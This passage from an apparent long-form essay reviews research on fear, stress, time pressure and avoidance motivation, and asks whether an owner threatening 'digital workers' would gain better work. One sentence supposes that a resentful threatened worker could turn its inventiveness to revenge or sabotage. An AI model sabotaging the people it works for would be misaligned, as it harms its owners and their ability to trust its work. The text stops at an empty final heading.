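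*Test Anxiety Does Not Predict Exam Performance When Knowledge Is Controlled For* (Theobald, Breitwieser and Brod, 2022) compared the two explanations using data from 309 German medical students. The students prepared for their final state exam on a website that recorded their answers to old exam questions for 100 days, including mock exams in the last 28 days. The real exam had 230 questions over three days. If anxiety interfered with recall, anxious students should have done worse in the real exam than their practice scores predicted.

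| Practice scores taken into account | Link between test anxiety and exam result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.20 | −0.31 to −0.09 |
| Mock exams | −0.07 | −0.15 to 0.01 |
| Earlier preparation | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.07 |

Most of the link between anxiety and exam results disappeared once Theobald and colleagues accounted for prior knowledge. Anxiety correlated more strongly with scores during preparation (−0.27) than with the exam result (−0.20). The comparison with mock exams does not rule out a small drop in performance on exam day, so the study is stronger evidence against a large interference effect than against a small one.

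Anxious students also improved less during the preparation period. Theobald and colleagues acknowledge that worry may have interfered with the students' learning. If so, adjusting for knowledge would hide some of anxiety's harm. But the daily records give little support for such interference, because students didn't answer fewer questions correctly on days when they began more anxious than usual. They were slightly more anxious the morning after a day with fewer correct answers, which suggests that gaps in knowledge cause some of the anxiety.

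The students were unusually able, reported their own exam results and had practised extensively on similar questions. Beilock and colleagues found in 2004 that practice can protect people from choking, so worry may do more damage when the problems are new. Kaminske acknowledges that the finding about these students seems to contradict accepted wisdom. But it fits two studies, from 2018 and 2021, that failed to confirm that students do better in an exam if they write about their worries beforehand.

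### Effort as a remedy for fear

A worker who was always afraid might produce good work as long as it had time, spare capacity and a choice of methods, so an owner who looked only at accuracy could miss the harm done by fear. The worker would be slower, or would make mistakes when a deadline was short or a problem unusually hard. In the proofreading example, the anxious worker needs 25 percent more time. An owner with cheap computing power might accept that, but would still do better with a calm worker who tried just as hard.

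Effort during a task can't replace knowledge a worker never acquired. If fear slows learning, a frightened digital worker would fall further behind in a job that required continual learning, even if it performed well each day with what it already knew. An owner might avoid this by training the worker while it was calm and threatening it only afterwards. That would suit work that stayed the same, but not research, where most of the learning happens on the job.

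## Studies of stress, time pressure and creativity

Research also requires new ideas, and a worker can know a subject well without having any. Psychologists usually call an idea creative if it is new and useful. Anxious people can often stay accurate by working longer, but nobody can reliably produce an original idea just by trying harder. Fear might therefore harm creative work more than proofreading or arithmetic.

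### How researchers measure creativity

In an idea-generation test, people have a few minutes to list uses for an ordinary object, such as a brick. Researchers count the ideas (fluency) and the kinds of idea (flexibility), and score how unusual the ideas are (originality). "Build a wall" and "build a shed" are two ideas of one kind, while "grind it up for pigment" adds a second.

A person's originality score often depends on how many ideas they list. If one idea in twenty is rare enough to earn a point, someone who lists 20 ideas earns one point on average, and someone who lists 10 earns half a point. Stress that merely slowed people's writing would then seem to make them less original. Some researchers avoid this problem by scoring only each person's best few ideas.

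Insight problems have a single answer that most people overlook. The psychologist Karl Duncker devised the best-known one, in which people have to fix a candle to a wall using some matches and a box of drawing pins. The solution is to empty the box, pin it to the wall and stand the candle in it. People tend to miss this because they see the box only as a container for the pins. In the Remote Associates Test, people instead have to find a word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake".

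Idea-generation tests are poor substitutes for research or design. They take minutes and need no expertise, and the ideas people list, such as uses for a brick, don't have to work. A researcher has to choose a problem, find out what others have tried, discard most of her ideas and perhaps spend a year on one that remains. In 2008 Kyung Hee Kim combined studies that compared scores on these tests with people's creative achievements. The average correlation was about 0.22, which means the scores accounted for about 5 percent of the variance in achievement.

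Workplace researchers often ask supervisors to rate how creative their employees are. The ratings cover real work over a long period, but supervisors don't hear the ideas that employees keep to themselves and may rate people they like more generously.

### Experiments that add stress

In 1962 Sam Glucksberg offered some volunteers money for solving the candle problem quickly. They took about three and a half minutes longer than volunteers who expected no money. When the pins lay beside the box, which makes the solution much easier to see, the paid volunteers were faster. Ariely and colleagues later found a similar pattern with key pressing and addition. In both studies the pressure came from a reward rather than a threat.

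In a small experiment published in 2007, Jessica Alexander, David Beversdorf and colleagues used the Trier test, a stressor closer to fear. It impaired volunteers' performance on word problems like those in the Remote Associates Test, unless they had taken a drug that blocks some of the effects of noradrenaline.

*The Relationship Between Stressors and Creativity* (Byron, Khazanchi and Nazarian, 2010) combined the results of 76 experiments, comprising 82 independent samples, and found that the effect of stress on creativity depended on the kind of stress and how strong it was. Stress from being judged had an inverted-U relationship with creativity. Compared with people who weren't being judged, people in mildly evaluative situations were more creative and people in highly evaluative situations were less creative. When the stress came from a lack of control, people were less creative the less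 control they had. This agrees with the results for the yoked dogs, although the volunteers' stress was much milder.

A newer meta-analysis, *The double-edged sword of stress* (Huang and Yu, 2025), gives less support to the finding that mild evaluation improves creativity. Experiments with one element of social judgement increased creativity slightly, but not statistically significantly, while experiments with three elements significantly reduced it. Tests reduced creativity, and competition had a positive effect that could easily have been due to chance. The evidence that harsh judgement harms creativity is therefore reasonably good, but there is only weak evidence that mild judgement improves it.

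In these experiments, competition, physical stress and challenging tasks reduced children's creativity, whereas adolescents and adults seemed to benefit from competition. Time pressure was the most harmful stressor for adults, whose creativity was fairly stable under the others. Digital workers would presumably have adult abilities, so the average for all ages may overstate how much most stressors would harm their creativity.

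### How mild evaluation could help

A volunteer listing uses for a brick has little reason to think of a twentieth if nobody will read her list. Telling her that someone will read it gives her a reason. It may also make her worry, but a little worry does no harm as long as she has working memory to spare. As more depends on the evaluation, she reaches a point where she can't try any harder, but her worry keeps growing and begins to take up the working memory she needs to think of more uses.

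A simple equation shows how these two effects could produce an inverted U. Suppose that evaluation of strength $e$ changes a person's score by

$$\Delta = ae - be^2$$

where $a$ measures how much evaluation increases effort and $b$ measures the harm from worry, which grows faster than the evaluation does. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.1, in units of standard deviation, then evaluation of strength 1 improves the score by 0.1, strength 2 makes no difference, and strength 3 lowers it by 0.3. The numbers are invented, but they give the same general pattern as the two meta-analyses. Performance is best when $e = a/2b$, so a task that is twice as sensitive to worry has its peak at half the pressure.

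If a person is already trying as hard as she can, $a$ is zero and any evaluation makes her perform worse. The volunteers in the calm groups often had no particular reason to do well, so mild evaluation may have helped only by giving them one. A worker who was interested in the problem, or who expected a modest reward for solving it, would already have a reason without a threat.

Harsh judgement may also make people censor themselves. Someone who thinks of a strange use for a brick may not write it down if she expects ridicule, and her score then falls even though she is thinking as creatively as before. An owner loses the idea whether fear prevents it or only keeps it unspoken, but only in the second case could he recover it by making it safe to suggest.

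Researchers found the inverted U by comparing experiments that differed in more than the amount of evaluation, so it doesn't show that any one person would improve and then get worse as the pressure on her increased. But Huang and Yu counted the elements of judgement in each experiment, which made the claim easier to refute than the versions of the Yerkes-Dodson law that Teigen criticised.

### The size of the harm

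Across all stressors, Huang and Yu found an average effect on creativity of $d = -0.20$, about the same as the effect on working memory in the 2016 meta-analysis. The table shows what their averages would mean if creativity scores were normally distributed and stress did not change their spread. A score counts as exceptional if it is more than two standard deviations above the average for unstressed people.

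| Stressor | Effect ($d$) | Chance that a stressed person beats an unstressed one | Exceptional scores per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 23 |
| Social evaluation | −0.08 (not significant) | 48% | 19 |
| All stressors combined | −0.20 | 44% | 14 |
| Non-social stressors, such as time pressure and physical stress | −0.45 | 38% | 7 |

Differences between people are much larger than the effects of stress. Two people chosen at random from the same group differ by an average of 1.13 standard deviations. The overall effect of stress is less than a fifth of that difference, and the effect of non-social stressors is about two fifths of it.

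Choosing the right person would therefore matter far more to an employer of humans than keeping that person calm. The same is true for an owner who can copy workers. The best of 100 randomly chosen people scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so copying that person would raise performance much more than moderate stress would lower it. But stress would lower the copies' scores too, and the owner can both copy the best person and keep the copies calm.

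The figure for non-social stressors is hard to apply to fear. Time pressure causes stress but also leaves less time to think, so people will have fewer ideas even if they are relaxed. A person with one hand in ice water is in pain, apart from any fear. The figure for severe social evaluation may be the most relevant, but being judged by an audience is still very different from being threatened with torture.

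### Fear, sadness and anger

Experiments on mood avoid some of these problems because they change how people feel without making the task harder. Researchers might show volunteers a sad film, or ask them to write about something that frightened them, before testing their creativity. *A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research* (Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad, 2008) combined 102 results from such experiments and from studies that measured people's existing moods.

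People in positive moods were slightly more creative than people in neutral moods, with a correlation of 0.15, or a $d$ of about 0.3. Negative moods as a group made almost no difference (−0.03). The difference between positive and negative moods was also too small to be significant (0.04). On these averages, an owner would gain little creativity from having happy workers rather than unhappy ones.

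However, the averages combine different kinds of unhappiness. Baas and colleagues classified moods by how pleasant they are, how much they activate a person, and whether they go with pursuing something good or avoiding something bad. Fear and anxiety are unpleasant, activating and directed at avoidance. People in these moods were less creative, especially on measures of flexibility. Sadness is also unpleasant, but it tends to slow people down, and it had no association with creativity. The unhappiness that threats cause therefore seems worse for creativity than unhappiness in general.

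Pleasant moods also differed in their effects. Happiness, which is activating, increased creativity the most, and relaxation increased it less. A contented but sleepy worker might therefore not produce many more ideas than a frightened one.

Another paper by the same three psychologists from the same year, *Hedonic tone and activation level in the mood-creativity link* (De Dreu, Baas and Nijstad, 2008), is hard to reconcile with this. In four studies, activating moods, which include fear and anger, led to more ideas and more original ones than deactivating moods such as sadness. If fear makes people less creative than a neutral mood does, and sadness makes no difference, frightened people should be less creative than sad ones.

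They proposed that people can reach an original idea in two ways. A pleasant activating mood encourages them to move flexibly between kinds of idea, while an unpleasant one makes them more likely to persist with one kind until they have used up the obvious possibilities. This may account for part of the conflict, since the meta-analysis found that fear harmed flexibility most. A frightened person might think of many uses for a brick as a weight and never consider grinding it up. Such persistence could still solve some problems, but it takes more effort, and the evidence for it comes from other research on avoidance motivation.

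People who are threatened may become angry instead of afraid. *The relationship between anger and creative performance* (2025), another meta-analysis, found that anger seemed to improve creativity, particularly when people were thinking of ways to cause harm. A worker who resented being threatened could therefore become more inventive at revenge or sabotage without getting any better at its job.

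### Time pressure at work

In laboratory tests, the task lasts a few minutes and nobody interrupts. In *Creativity Under the Gun*, Amabile, Hadley and Kramer (2002) instead studied real projects. They sent a short questionnaire every working day to 177 employees in 22 project teams at seven American companies. Senior managers had picked the teams because their work called for creativity. The employees rated the day's time pressure from 1 to 7 and described one event that stood out. The researchers then looked for signs of creative thinking in the descriptions from 9,134 completed questionnaires.

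People were 45 percent less likely to show creative thinking on days when they gave time pressure the highest rating than on other days. If 20 percent of entries on other days showed creative thinking, 11 percent would on the highest-pressure days. Creative thinking was also less common for the next two days. Time pressure in the first week of a project predicted less creative thinking throughout the project's first half, which lasted three weeks to four months.

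The employees, however, generally rated themselves as more creative when they were under more pressure. Amabile and colleagues concluded that people misjudge their own creativity. If so, managers who ask their staff whether deadlines help would get the wrong answer.

The researchers counted a diary entry as creative thinking if it mentioned having ideas, learning, remembering or concentrating, a much broader measure than the name suggests. Marketplace (2012) describes the result more narrowly, as a 45 percent fall in the chance of having a new idea or solving a complex problem. Each entry also described only one event. On a frantic day, a missed delivery may stand out more than a clever idea that came an hour earlier, so the diaries could exaggerate the loss of creative thinking.

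Fear was not the obvious cause either. On days of high pressure, people worked longer hours, switched between activities more often and complained of interruptions, but they also tended to feel more energetic and more involved in their work. Amabile and colleagues read samples of entries from the extremes and noticed that creative thinking was more likely when people could concentrate on one activity for most of the day. Some people managed this even under great pressure, and felt that they were on a mission, so an employer could protect concentration without removing the deadline.

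Amabile and colleagues give the Apollo 13 mission of 1970 as an example of creativity in an emergency. After an explosion, engineers on the ground had a few hours to design an air filter from materials the astronauts had on board, including the cover of a manual. The astronauts built it and survived. This shows that very high stakes don't always prevent original thinking, but the engineers were in no danger, and they had one problem to solve, the right materials and a cause they believed in. People are also more likely to remember emergencies that someone solved than those in which nobody found a solution.

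### Who benefits from a deadline

Other field studies have found that moderate time pressure can help some people. Baer and Oldham (2006), in *The curvilinear relation between experienced creative time pressure and creativity*, had 10 supervisors rate the creativity of 170 employees of a manufacturing company. Creativity peaked at intermediate time pressure (an inverted U) only among employees who were very open to new experiences and whose supervisors and colleagues also supported their creativity. A result limited to people with both advantages could easily arise by chance in a sample this small, so it needs replication. If it holds, it suggests that pressure works best alongside support, which an owner who relied on fear would probably provide little of.

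The effect of time pressure may also depend on the kind of creativity. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *A New Perspective on Time Pressure and Creativity*, distinguished radical creativity (groundbreaking ideas) from incremental creativity (small practical improvements). They collected data from 203 employees and their supervisors at several points. Employees under more time pressure spent less effort looking for knowledge outside their organisation, and this was associated with less radical creativity. The harm was smaller for people who planned far ahead. Moderate pressure was best for incremental creativity, because it went with more effort to learn from colleagues and other sources inside the organisation.

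Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how deadlines direct attention. Searching outside the organisation takes a long time and often produces nothing useful, so people drop it first when they are in a hurry. Asking a colleague is quicker and more likely to help with the immediate task. Their explanation resembles Easterbrook's idea that emotion reduces the number of cues people use, though here people may be choosing sensibly how to use limited time.

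If the distinction holds up, it supports part of Bostrom's worry about employers who don't value creative leaps, since an employer who wanted only small improvements would have less reason to avoid pressure. Even that employer would have reason to avoid very high pressure, because incremental creativity also fell under it.

Time pressure can both help and harm creativity in the same workforce. Yu and Wang (2022), in *Dual Influencing Paths of Time Pressure on Employee Creativity*, followed 342 pairs of employees and supervisors. Time pressure was associated with more burnout, which was linked to lower creativity, but also with more job crafting, in which employees reshape their own tasks, and this was linked to higher creativity. Job crafting depends on the freedom to change how the work is done, so an owner who dictated every step under threat of punishment would lose that benefit while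 the burnout remained.

None of these field studies assigned deadlines at random. Employees with few ideas may fall behind and then feel short of time, which would make pressure look more harmful than it is. Managers may also give the most urgent projects to their most inventive staff, which would make pressure look less harmful than it is.

A deadline is also a poorer model of a threat than job insecurity, since people who expect to lose their jobs fear something serious that they may be unable to prevent. Researchers have linked job insecurity to lower creativity much more consistently than they have time pressure. Fear is one possible explanation, but employees who expect to be gone in six months also have little reason to care whether the company's next product is good.

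## Evidence that avoidance motivation helps

The threat of losing her job gives an employee a reason to work well only if doing so could save it. Psychologists call effort to prevent a bad outcome "avoidance motivation". An owner who threatened digital workers would be relying on this motivation, but most stress experiments leave it out.

### Working to keep shocks away

In 1953, decades before his book against coercion, Sidman published a procedure in which rats' only reward for pressing a lever was avoiding shocks. Brief shocks came at regular intervals without warning, and each press postponed the next one. For example, if shocks come every 5 seconds and a press prevents them for 20 seconds, a rat gets 720 shocks an hour if it never presses and none if it presses every 19 seconds. Sidman's rats learned to press steadily and avoided most of the shocks.

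In the same year, Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne reported training dogs in the same kind of divided box that Overmier and Seligman used. A signal came ten seconds before a very strong shock, and after only a few shocks the dogs learned to jump the barrier before the shock came. When Solomon and Wynne, with Leon Kamin, turned the shock off permanently, dogs typically kept jumping for 200 trials or more, often faster than before. The dogs also looked much calmer than they had at the start.

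For an owner, the most attractive feature of threats is probably that their effect can outlast the punishment. A rat that works for food slows down some time after the food stops, but a dog that always jumps in time to avoid a shock never finds out that the shocks have stopped. A few early punishments could therefore keep a worker going for a long time, which fits Dari-Mattiacci's point that threats cost little when workers comply. If experienced workers were as calm as the dogs, fear would also do little harm to their thinking.

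But the dogs persisted because they didn't learn that their situation had changed. When the researchers electrified the far side of the box, so that jumping now caused pain, most of the dogs still jumped. A worker like this would be useful only for a task that never changed.

The required action also matters. In 1970 the psychologist Robert Bolles pointed out that rats learn to run away from a shock in a few trials, but many take a very long time to learn to press a lever to avoid one, and some never do. He argued that frightened animals mostly fall back on natural defences such as fleeing and freezing, so they learn quickly only if one of these works; debugging software doesn't resemble either defence.

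### Checking when mistakes are punished

Checking one's work takes judgement, unlike jumping a barrier. In *Checking responses of goal- and sign-trackers are differentially affected by threat*, Vousden, Paulcan and colleagues (2020) gave rats two levers. Only one produced food at any given time, and which one it was changed unpredictably. A rat could press a third lever at the back of the box to turn on a light above the working lever. Pressing the third lever again while the light was on did nothing, so the researchers could count useful and useless checks separately.

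They then shocked the rats for each press on the wrong food lever, raising the current every two sessions from 0.1 to 0.5 milliamperes. The table gives the weakest shock at which each kind of behaviour reliably changed.

| Behaviour | Change | Weakest effective shock |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the wrong lever | Fell | 0.2 mA |
| Useful checking | Rose | 0.3 mA |
| Useless checking | Rose | 0.4 mA |
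| Pressing the right lever | Fell | 0.4 mA |

When the shocks were 0.3 milliamperes, the rats made fewer mistakes and checked more, with no reliable loss of productive work. Stronger shocks made them do more useless checks and press the right lever less often. Vousden and colleagues write in their abstract that threat did not affect useless checking, but their results show that it rose in every group of rats. The shocks always went from weak to strong, so some of the changes could also reflect how long the punishment had lasted.

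This is the best animal evidence that punishing errors can improve work that involves some thought. It also supports Clark's suggestion that a penalty for mistakes has different effects from pain or fear during the task. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the box features of a place where the rats had received shocks whatever they did. Only some rats then did more useful checking, and the rats as a whole became slightly worse at following the light. The loss of accuracy did not recur in a repeat of the test with other rats.

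After the punishment ended, most rats went back to checking as little as before, but six kept making useful checks at a high rate through all the sessions without shocks. These six had earlier shown sign-tracking, which means they approached a lever that signalled food instead of the tray where the food arrived. Such persistence could slow a worker down because each check takes time, but six rats are too few to show how common it would be.

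The persistent checkers' behavior may still have been controllable. In a follow-up with 95 rats, *Probing the habitual and compulsive-like basis of (dys)functional checking*, researchers punished useful checking itself with shocks. All the rats did less of it as the shocks got stronger, and sign-trackers responded much like the others.

### Promotion and prevention

Research on people mostly uses milder methods. The psychologist E. Tory Higgins distinguished two ways of pursuing the same goal. A student with a promotion focus treats a good mark as something to gain and eagerly looks for ways to get it. A student with a prevention focus treats it as a duty and tries not to make mistakes. Some people lean towards one or the other, and researchers can induce either focus by describing the same payment as a bonus to win or as money to avoid losing.

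Crowe and Higgins, in *Regulatory focus and strategic inclinations* (1997), tested how a promotion focus and a prevention focus affect decisions. Volunteers had to say whether each word on a screen had been on an earlier list. Those with a promotion focus were more inclined to say yes, which raises both hits (saying yes to a listed word) and false alarms (saying yes to a new one). Those with a prevention focus were more inclined to say no and took longer to answer. They also gave up sooner on difficult problems and repeated themselves more when asked for varied answers.

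People who answer "no" more often on a memory test don't necessarily remember better. Similarly, a code reviewer who is anxious about approving a bad change will catch more bad changes by rejecting more changes overall, including good ones.

Förster, Higgins and Bianco (2003) asked volunteers to join numbered dots into pictures. A promotion focus made people faster, and a prevention focus made them miss fewer dots. Both tendencies grew stronger as people got closer to finishing. In a proofreading task, people with a promotion focus worked faster, while those with a prevention focus were better at finding the difficult errors. The proofreading result is evidence that avoidance motivation can improve the quality of work that requires thought, not just mindless work.

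The benefit of avoidance motivation probably depends on having enough time. In a series of preregistered experiments, regulatory focus did not affect people's responses when they had to react quickly, and a bias that appeared in a word recognition task disappeared under time pressure.

Caution can also reduce output when a job is complex. Wallace, Little and Shull (2008), in *The Moderating Effects of Task Complexity*, measured the regulatory focus of 151 students with a questionnaire, then randomly assigned them to fly a simulated attack helicopter on either a simple mission or a complex one with rougher terrain, poorer visibility and moving targets. Students with a stronger prevention focus flew more safely on either mission but achieved less on the complex one. Students with a stronger promotion focus achieved more on the complex mission but flew less safely. Wallace and colleagues suggest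 that people have enough attention to be both safe and productive on a simple task, but have to choose between the two on a complex one.

Whether caution pays then depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose an eager worker processes 100 invoices an hour and gets 5 wrong, while a cautious one processes 80 and gets 2 wrong. If each invoice processed is worth $v$ and each mistake costs $c$, the cautious worker is more valuable when

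$$80v - 2c > 100v - 5c$$

which means that $c$ must be more than about $6.7v$. The numbers are invented, but an owner whose workers approved payments or monitored a power station might well be above the threshold. One whose workers wrote rough drafts for someone else to correct would probably be below it.

### Fewer impulsive errors under threat of shock

The threat of real pain can also make people more careful. Robinson, Krimsky and Grillon (2013), in *The impact of induced anxiety on response inhibition*, used a version of the test that Dang and Shields argued about. Every two seconds, 22 volunteers saw a symbol. They had to press the space bar for an equals sign and do nothing for the letter O, which appeared less than a tenth of the time. Pressing becomes automatic, so people often press for the O too. During half the blocks, the volunteers might get a shock however they responded. They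 received two shocks in about 15 minutes.

The volunteers wrongly pressed for 30 percent of the Os when safe and 21 percent under threat. They were no slower under threat, and equally accurate with the equals signs. Each condition had 18 Os, so the average volunteer made between one and two fewer mistakes under threat. The experiment needs a larger replication because this difference is so small.

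Robinson and colleagues think that anxiety made it easier to hold back an automatic movement. They consider it less likely that the volunteers were more awake or saw the O more clearly, since the O was easy to see anyway. Under threat, the volunteers reported more anxious thoughts and fewer unrelated ones, but they thought about the task about as often as they did without it. Fear may have mainly replaced daydreaming with worry, which would do little harm to performance on a test this easy.

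Other experiments have not consistently found the same benefit. In *The impact of induced anxiety on affective response inhibition*, volunteers saw emotional faces instead of plain symbols. Threat of shock slowed their responses, and in the first of the two experiments it did not improve their overall ability to withhold responses. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition* describes two experiments by one research group on a task in which people had to ignore misleading words. Threat worsened performance in one and improved it in the other.

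In *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, threat had nearly the opposite effect. Volunteers had to shoot an opponent who drew a gun but not one who drew a phone. Threat of shock made them shoot faster and hit more armed opponents. In the larger of two experiments, it also made them shoot more of the opponents holding phones. Perhaps a threat favours whichever response feels protective, which was waiting in Robinson's test and shooting in this one. If so, fear would make a worker careful only when being careful felt safe.

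### Creative work at a higher price

Creativity is a harder test, since stress lowers it slightly on average and fear seems to harm it more than sadness does. In *Necessity is the mother of invention*, Roskes, De Dreu and Nijstad (2012) proposed that people trying to avoid something can still be creative, but have to work harder because they think less flexibly. In five experiments, people with avoidance motivation were as creative as people pursuing something good only when creativity helped them reach their goal, because otherwise they didn't make the extra effort.

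People with avoidance motivation found creative tasks more difficult, and the effort left them more drained. Their creativity also suffered more when they had to hold something else in working memory at the same time. This resembles Eysenck's account of anxious people, who keep up the quality of their work as long as they have effort to spare. Marieke Roskes's dissertation, *Motivated creativity* (2013), suggests that avoidance motivation may therefore work for short projects but become counterproductive over long ones. However, feeling drained after an hour in a laboratory is only indirect evidence about months of work.

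In *When prevention promotes creativity* (2011), Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad compared people who were still trying to prevent something bad with people who had succeeded. They measured creative insight in three studies and original ideas in a fourth. People who had an unfulfilled prevention goal or felt afraid were about as creative as people with a promotion focus. Those who had reached safety and felt relieved were less creative. The researchers attributed the difference to activation, the feeling of being energised.

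On this account, an owner who wanted creative work would have to keep the danger unresolved, because a worker that felt safe would lose its energy. Solomon and Wynne's dogs kept jumping after they had calmed down, but they only had to repeat an action they already knew, and a worker that needs a new idea every time may have to stay afraid.

But excitement also energises people, and the fearful volunteers were no more creative than the eager ones. The studies therefore give an owner no reason to choose fear over excitement when both are available. They also don't establish whether a prevention focus is harmless. In *Competitive mindsets, creativity, and the role of regulatory focus*, a prevention focus reduced later creativity, and Baas and colleagues' own 2008 meta-analysis suggests the same.

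*Time Pressure Undermines Performance More Under Avoidance Than Approach Motivation*, by Roskes, Elliot and colleagues, reports four experiments in which time pressure harmed performance more when people were trying to avoid a bad outcome than when they were pursuing a good one. This was true even on tasks that suited a careful way of thinking. The researchers found no evidence that stressful emotions caused the difference, so the problem may be that avoidance uses more attention and effort, which a deadline also demands. *Why Is Avoidance Motivation Problematic, and What Can Be Done About It?*, a review by Roskes, Elliot and De Dreu, recommends removing other stressors from people with avoidance motivation. An owner who punished workers for missing tight deadlines would instead combine avoidance motivation with time pressure.

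### Avoidance goals at school, at work and in sport

Outside the laboratory, people who aim to avoid failure usually perform slightly worse, though not in sport, where avoidance goals had no negative link with performance. These findings come from *A Meta-Analysis of Self-Reported Achievement Goals and Nonself-Report Performance* (Van Yperen, Blaga and Postmes, 2014), which combined 98 papers with 33,983 participants and excluded studies in which people rated their own performance. It also found that aiming to do well was associated with better performance.

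They also report average correlations from two earlier meta-analyses, one led by Chris Hulleman and one by Lisa Baranik.

| Goal | Hulleman | Baranik |
|---|---|---|
| To do better than before | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| To do better than others | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Not to do worse than before | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Not to do worse than others | −0.13 | −0.18 |

These relationships are weak. With a correlation of −0.13 and normally distributed scores, about 46 percent of the people who care more than average about not doing worse than others would perform above average. A third meta-analysis, of adults in education and work, found almost no link between this goal and academic performance (−0.06).

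It is also unclear whether avoidance goals lower performance or whether students adopt them because they expect to do badly. A student who expects to fail has reason to focus on avoiding failure, just as Theobald's medical students had reason to worry about what they didn't know. Van Yperen and colleagues left out experiments that assigned people a goal, so their averages can't show which explanation is right. According to *When pursuing bad goals for good reasons makes it even worse*, students who aim not to do worse than others also tend to be less interested in the material, study it more superficially and worry more about exams. Superficial study could explain why they do worse, but it might also result from finding the subject hard.

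In a meta-analysis with 550 effect sizes on how employees cope with stress at work, those who focused on achieving gains also performed better, and those who focused on preventing losses performed worse. Because the overall averages are evidence against threats, any case for them has to rely on particular kinds of task.

### Which tasks benefit

Elliot, Schüler and colleagues (2013) conclude that avoidance motivation suits tasks that require simple persistence or vigilant attention to detail, with little need to manipulate information mentally. Monitoring an alarm, checking entries against a list and following a safety rule fit this description, but designing a program or choosing a research question doesn't. Proofreading partly fits, and the experiment by Förster and colleagues suggests the benefit can extend to errors that are hard to find.

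The effect of feedback depends on the task in a similar way. In *Task type as a moderator of positive/negative feedback effects*, people associated creative tasks with promotion and tasks requiring vigilance with prevention. Praise improved performance on the creative tasks ($d = 0.67$, in a sample of only 55), while criticism worked better on the vigilance tasks. Part of the benefit of criticism may come from the information it contains, as with Muenzinger's shocks.

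Many digital jobs combine both kinds of task. A programmer, for example, writes new code and then checks it. An owner could give these tasks to two different workers and threaten only the checker, but instructions to work slowly, or a modest payment for each error found, might produce the same caution. None of these human experiments compared threatened participants with calm ones who had strong reasons to be careful, so they can't show that fear adds any benefit.

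### From mild framing to severe fear

In a well-known experiment by Ronald Friedman and Jens Förster (2001), volunteers drew a path through a paper maze to lead a cartoon mouse either to some cheese or away from an owl. Those who had saved it from the owl were less creative afterwards than those who had led it to the cheese. Experiments like this can show how people think when they are trying to prevent something, but they provide almost no evidence about terror, because a cartoon owl doesn't frighten people. The same limitation applies to experiments in which people stand to lose a few dollars.

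Few experiments have exposed people to severe threats. In 1962 Mitchell Berkun and colleagues reported some in which soldiers were led to believe that their aircraft was failing or that stray artillery fire was landing near them. The soldiers on the aircraft did worse on written tasks than soldiers on the ground. Most of the evidence comes from animals, and there the effect depends on the action required. Solomon and Wynne's dogs learned to jump even though the shocks were intense. In the 1960s, K. E. Moyer and James Korn found that stronger shocks made rats worse at learning to run back and forth between two compartments, but not at learning to run in one direction. Running back means entering a place where the rat has just been shocked, so it has to act against its fear. A programmer who feared punishment would face a similar conflict whenever the best solution was also the one most likely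 to fail.

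## Studies of chronic stress, memory and the brain

Berkun's soldiers knew within hours that they were safe, but a digital worker whose owner relied on threats might be afraid for months. Researchers investigate the effects of prolonged stress by stressing rats for weeks and examining their brains, or by studying people who have been under long-term stress from work, exams or war service.

### Changes in the neurons of rats

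Researchers commonly study chronic stress in rats through restraint, confining a rat so that it can hardly move, often for six hours a day over three weeks. Some studies examine how stress affects dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives most of its signals. Other neurons connect to dendrites at tiny spines. In 1992 Watanabe, Gould and McEwen reported that repeated stress shrank dendrites in part of the rat hippocampus, a region that animals and people need to form memories. In 2004 Radley and colleagues reported that stress also changed dendrites in the medial prefrontal cortex.

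Restraint shortens the affected prefrontal dendrites by about 20 percent and reduces their spines by about 16 percent, according to *Complex housing causes a robust increase in dendritic complexity and spine density*. If the 16 percent reduction applies to the branches that remain, the neurons lose about a third of their spines (1 − 0.80 × 0.84 ≈ 0.33).

*Stress Leads to Contrasting Effects* describes experiments in which researchers immobilised rats for two hours a day. After ten days, dendrites had shrunk in the hippocampus but grown in the basolateral amygdala. The table summarises the usual findings in young male rats.

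| Region | Change in dendrites | Behaviour that goes with it | Three to four weeks after the stress ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | Shrink | Poorer memory for places | Recovered |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | Shrink | Poorer working memory and switching of attention | Recovered, or partly recovered |
| Basolateral amygdala | Grow | More anxiety | Often still enlarged |

The prefrontal changes matter most for complex work. In *Stress-induced alterations in prefrontal cortical dendritic morphology predict selective impairments*, Liston, Miller and Goldwater (2006) tested two ways that rats adapt to a changed rule. In a typical task of this type, a rat learns that the smell of a bowl shows whether it contains food. The researcher may then make texture the signal instead, so that the rat has to shift its attention, or keep smell as the signal but switch which smell means food, which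 is called a reversal. Three weeks of restraint made rats worse at shifting attention but not at reversals, although the two are about equally hard.

Rats with shorter dendrites also tended to be worse at shifting attention, but the correlation was not statistically significant. *Regional differences in acute corticosterone-induced dendritic remodeling in the rat brain* found that working memory got worse when prefrontal dendrites shrank, but notes that this evidence is also correlational. Stress could change the dendrites while impairing thinking in some other way.

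The type of stress also matters. *Understanding stress* reports that when researchers used a changing series of stressors instead of immobilisation, the hippocampal neurons did not change and some neurons in the amygdala shrank. In most of these experiments the rats, like Seligman and Maier's yoked dogs, could do nothing to prevent the stress, so the results may overstate the harm to a worker who can stay safe by working well.

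### Recovery, age and sex

*Dendritic Spines in Depression* lists an experiment in which one hour of restraint a day for a week reduced prefrontal spines, but shrinkage in the hippocampus generally takes several weeks, according to *Neuropathology of stress*. In young rats, much of the damage disappears about as fast as it developed.

However, the amygdala may recover more slowly than the hippocampus. In the immobilisation experiments, the hippocampus had recovered 21 days after the stress ended, but dendrites in the amygdala were still enlarged. A rat in this state may remember normally but still be unusually anxious. The evidence is inconsistent, though. *Stress-Induced Morphological, Cellular and Molecular Changes in the Brain* describes one study that found slower recovery in the amygdala and a later study that scanned the animals repeatedly and did not confirm this.

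Nearly all the prefrontal experiments in *Dendritic Spines in Depression* used male rats, most of them young. In one of the few that included females, a week of restraint shrank the males' dendrites and enlarged the females', an effect that depended on the hormone estradiol. In another experiment, dendrites recovered after the stress in young rats but not in old ones. Dendrites therefore do not always shrink under stress and recover afterward, even in rats.

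### Pressing for unwanted food

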